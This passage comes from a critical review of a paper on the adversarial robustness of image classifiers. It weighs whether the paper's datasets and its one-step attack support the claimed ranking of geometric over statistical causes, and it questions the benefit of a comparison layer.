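- ordinary ImageNet objects;
- random noise sorted into bands of brightness, where the classes are far apart.

The network was least robust on the styles and most robust on the bands. When the bands overlapped more, robustness fell.

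Many defences improve robustness by reducing a suspected cause. The paper rightly argues that to show it really is a cause, researchers should also make it worse and check that robustness falls. Its three datasets do this by varying distance in both directions from ImageNet objects. But the datasets also differ in many other ways, and a network can classify the noise images simply by averaging their pixels.

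They conclude that geometric factors are more direct causes, while statistical ones mainly magnify the problem, especially by raising confidence in wrong answers. The evidence for this ranking is weak because they used only the one-step attack. They chose it because a strong attack might have hidden the differences between their classifiers. If so, none of the changes would give much protection against PGD, and we can't tell which factor matters most against a strong attack. The benefit of the comparison layer is especially doubtful, because the layer may have made the gradient less useful to the attacker without moving the errors any further from the original inputs.
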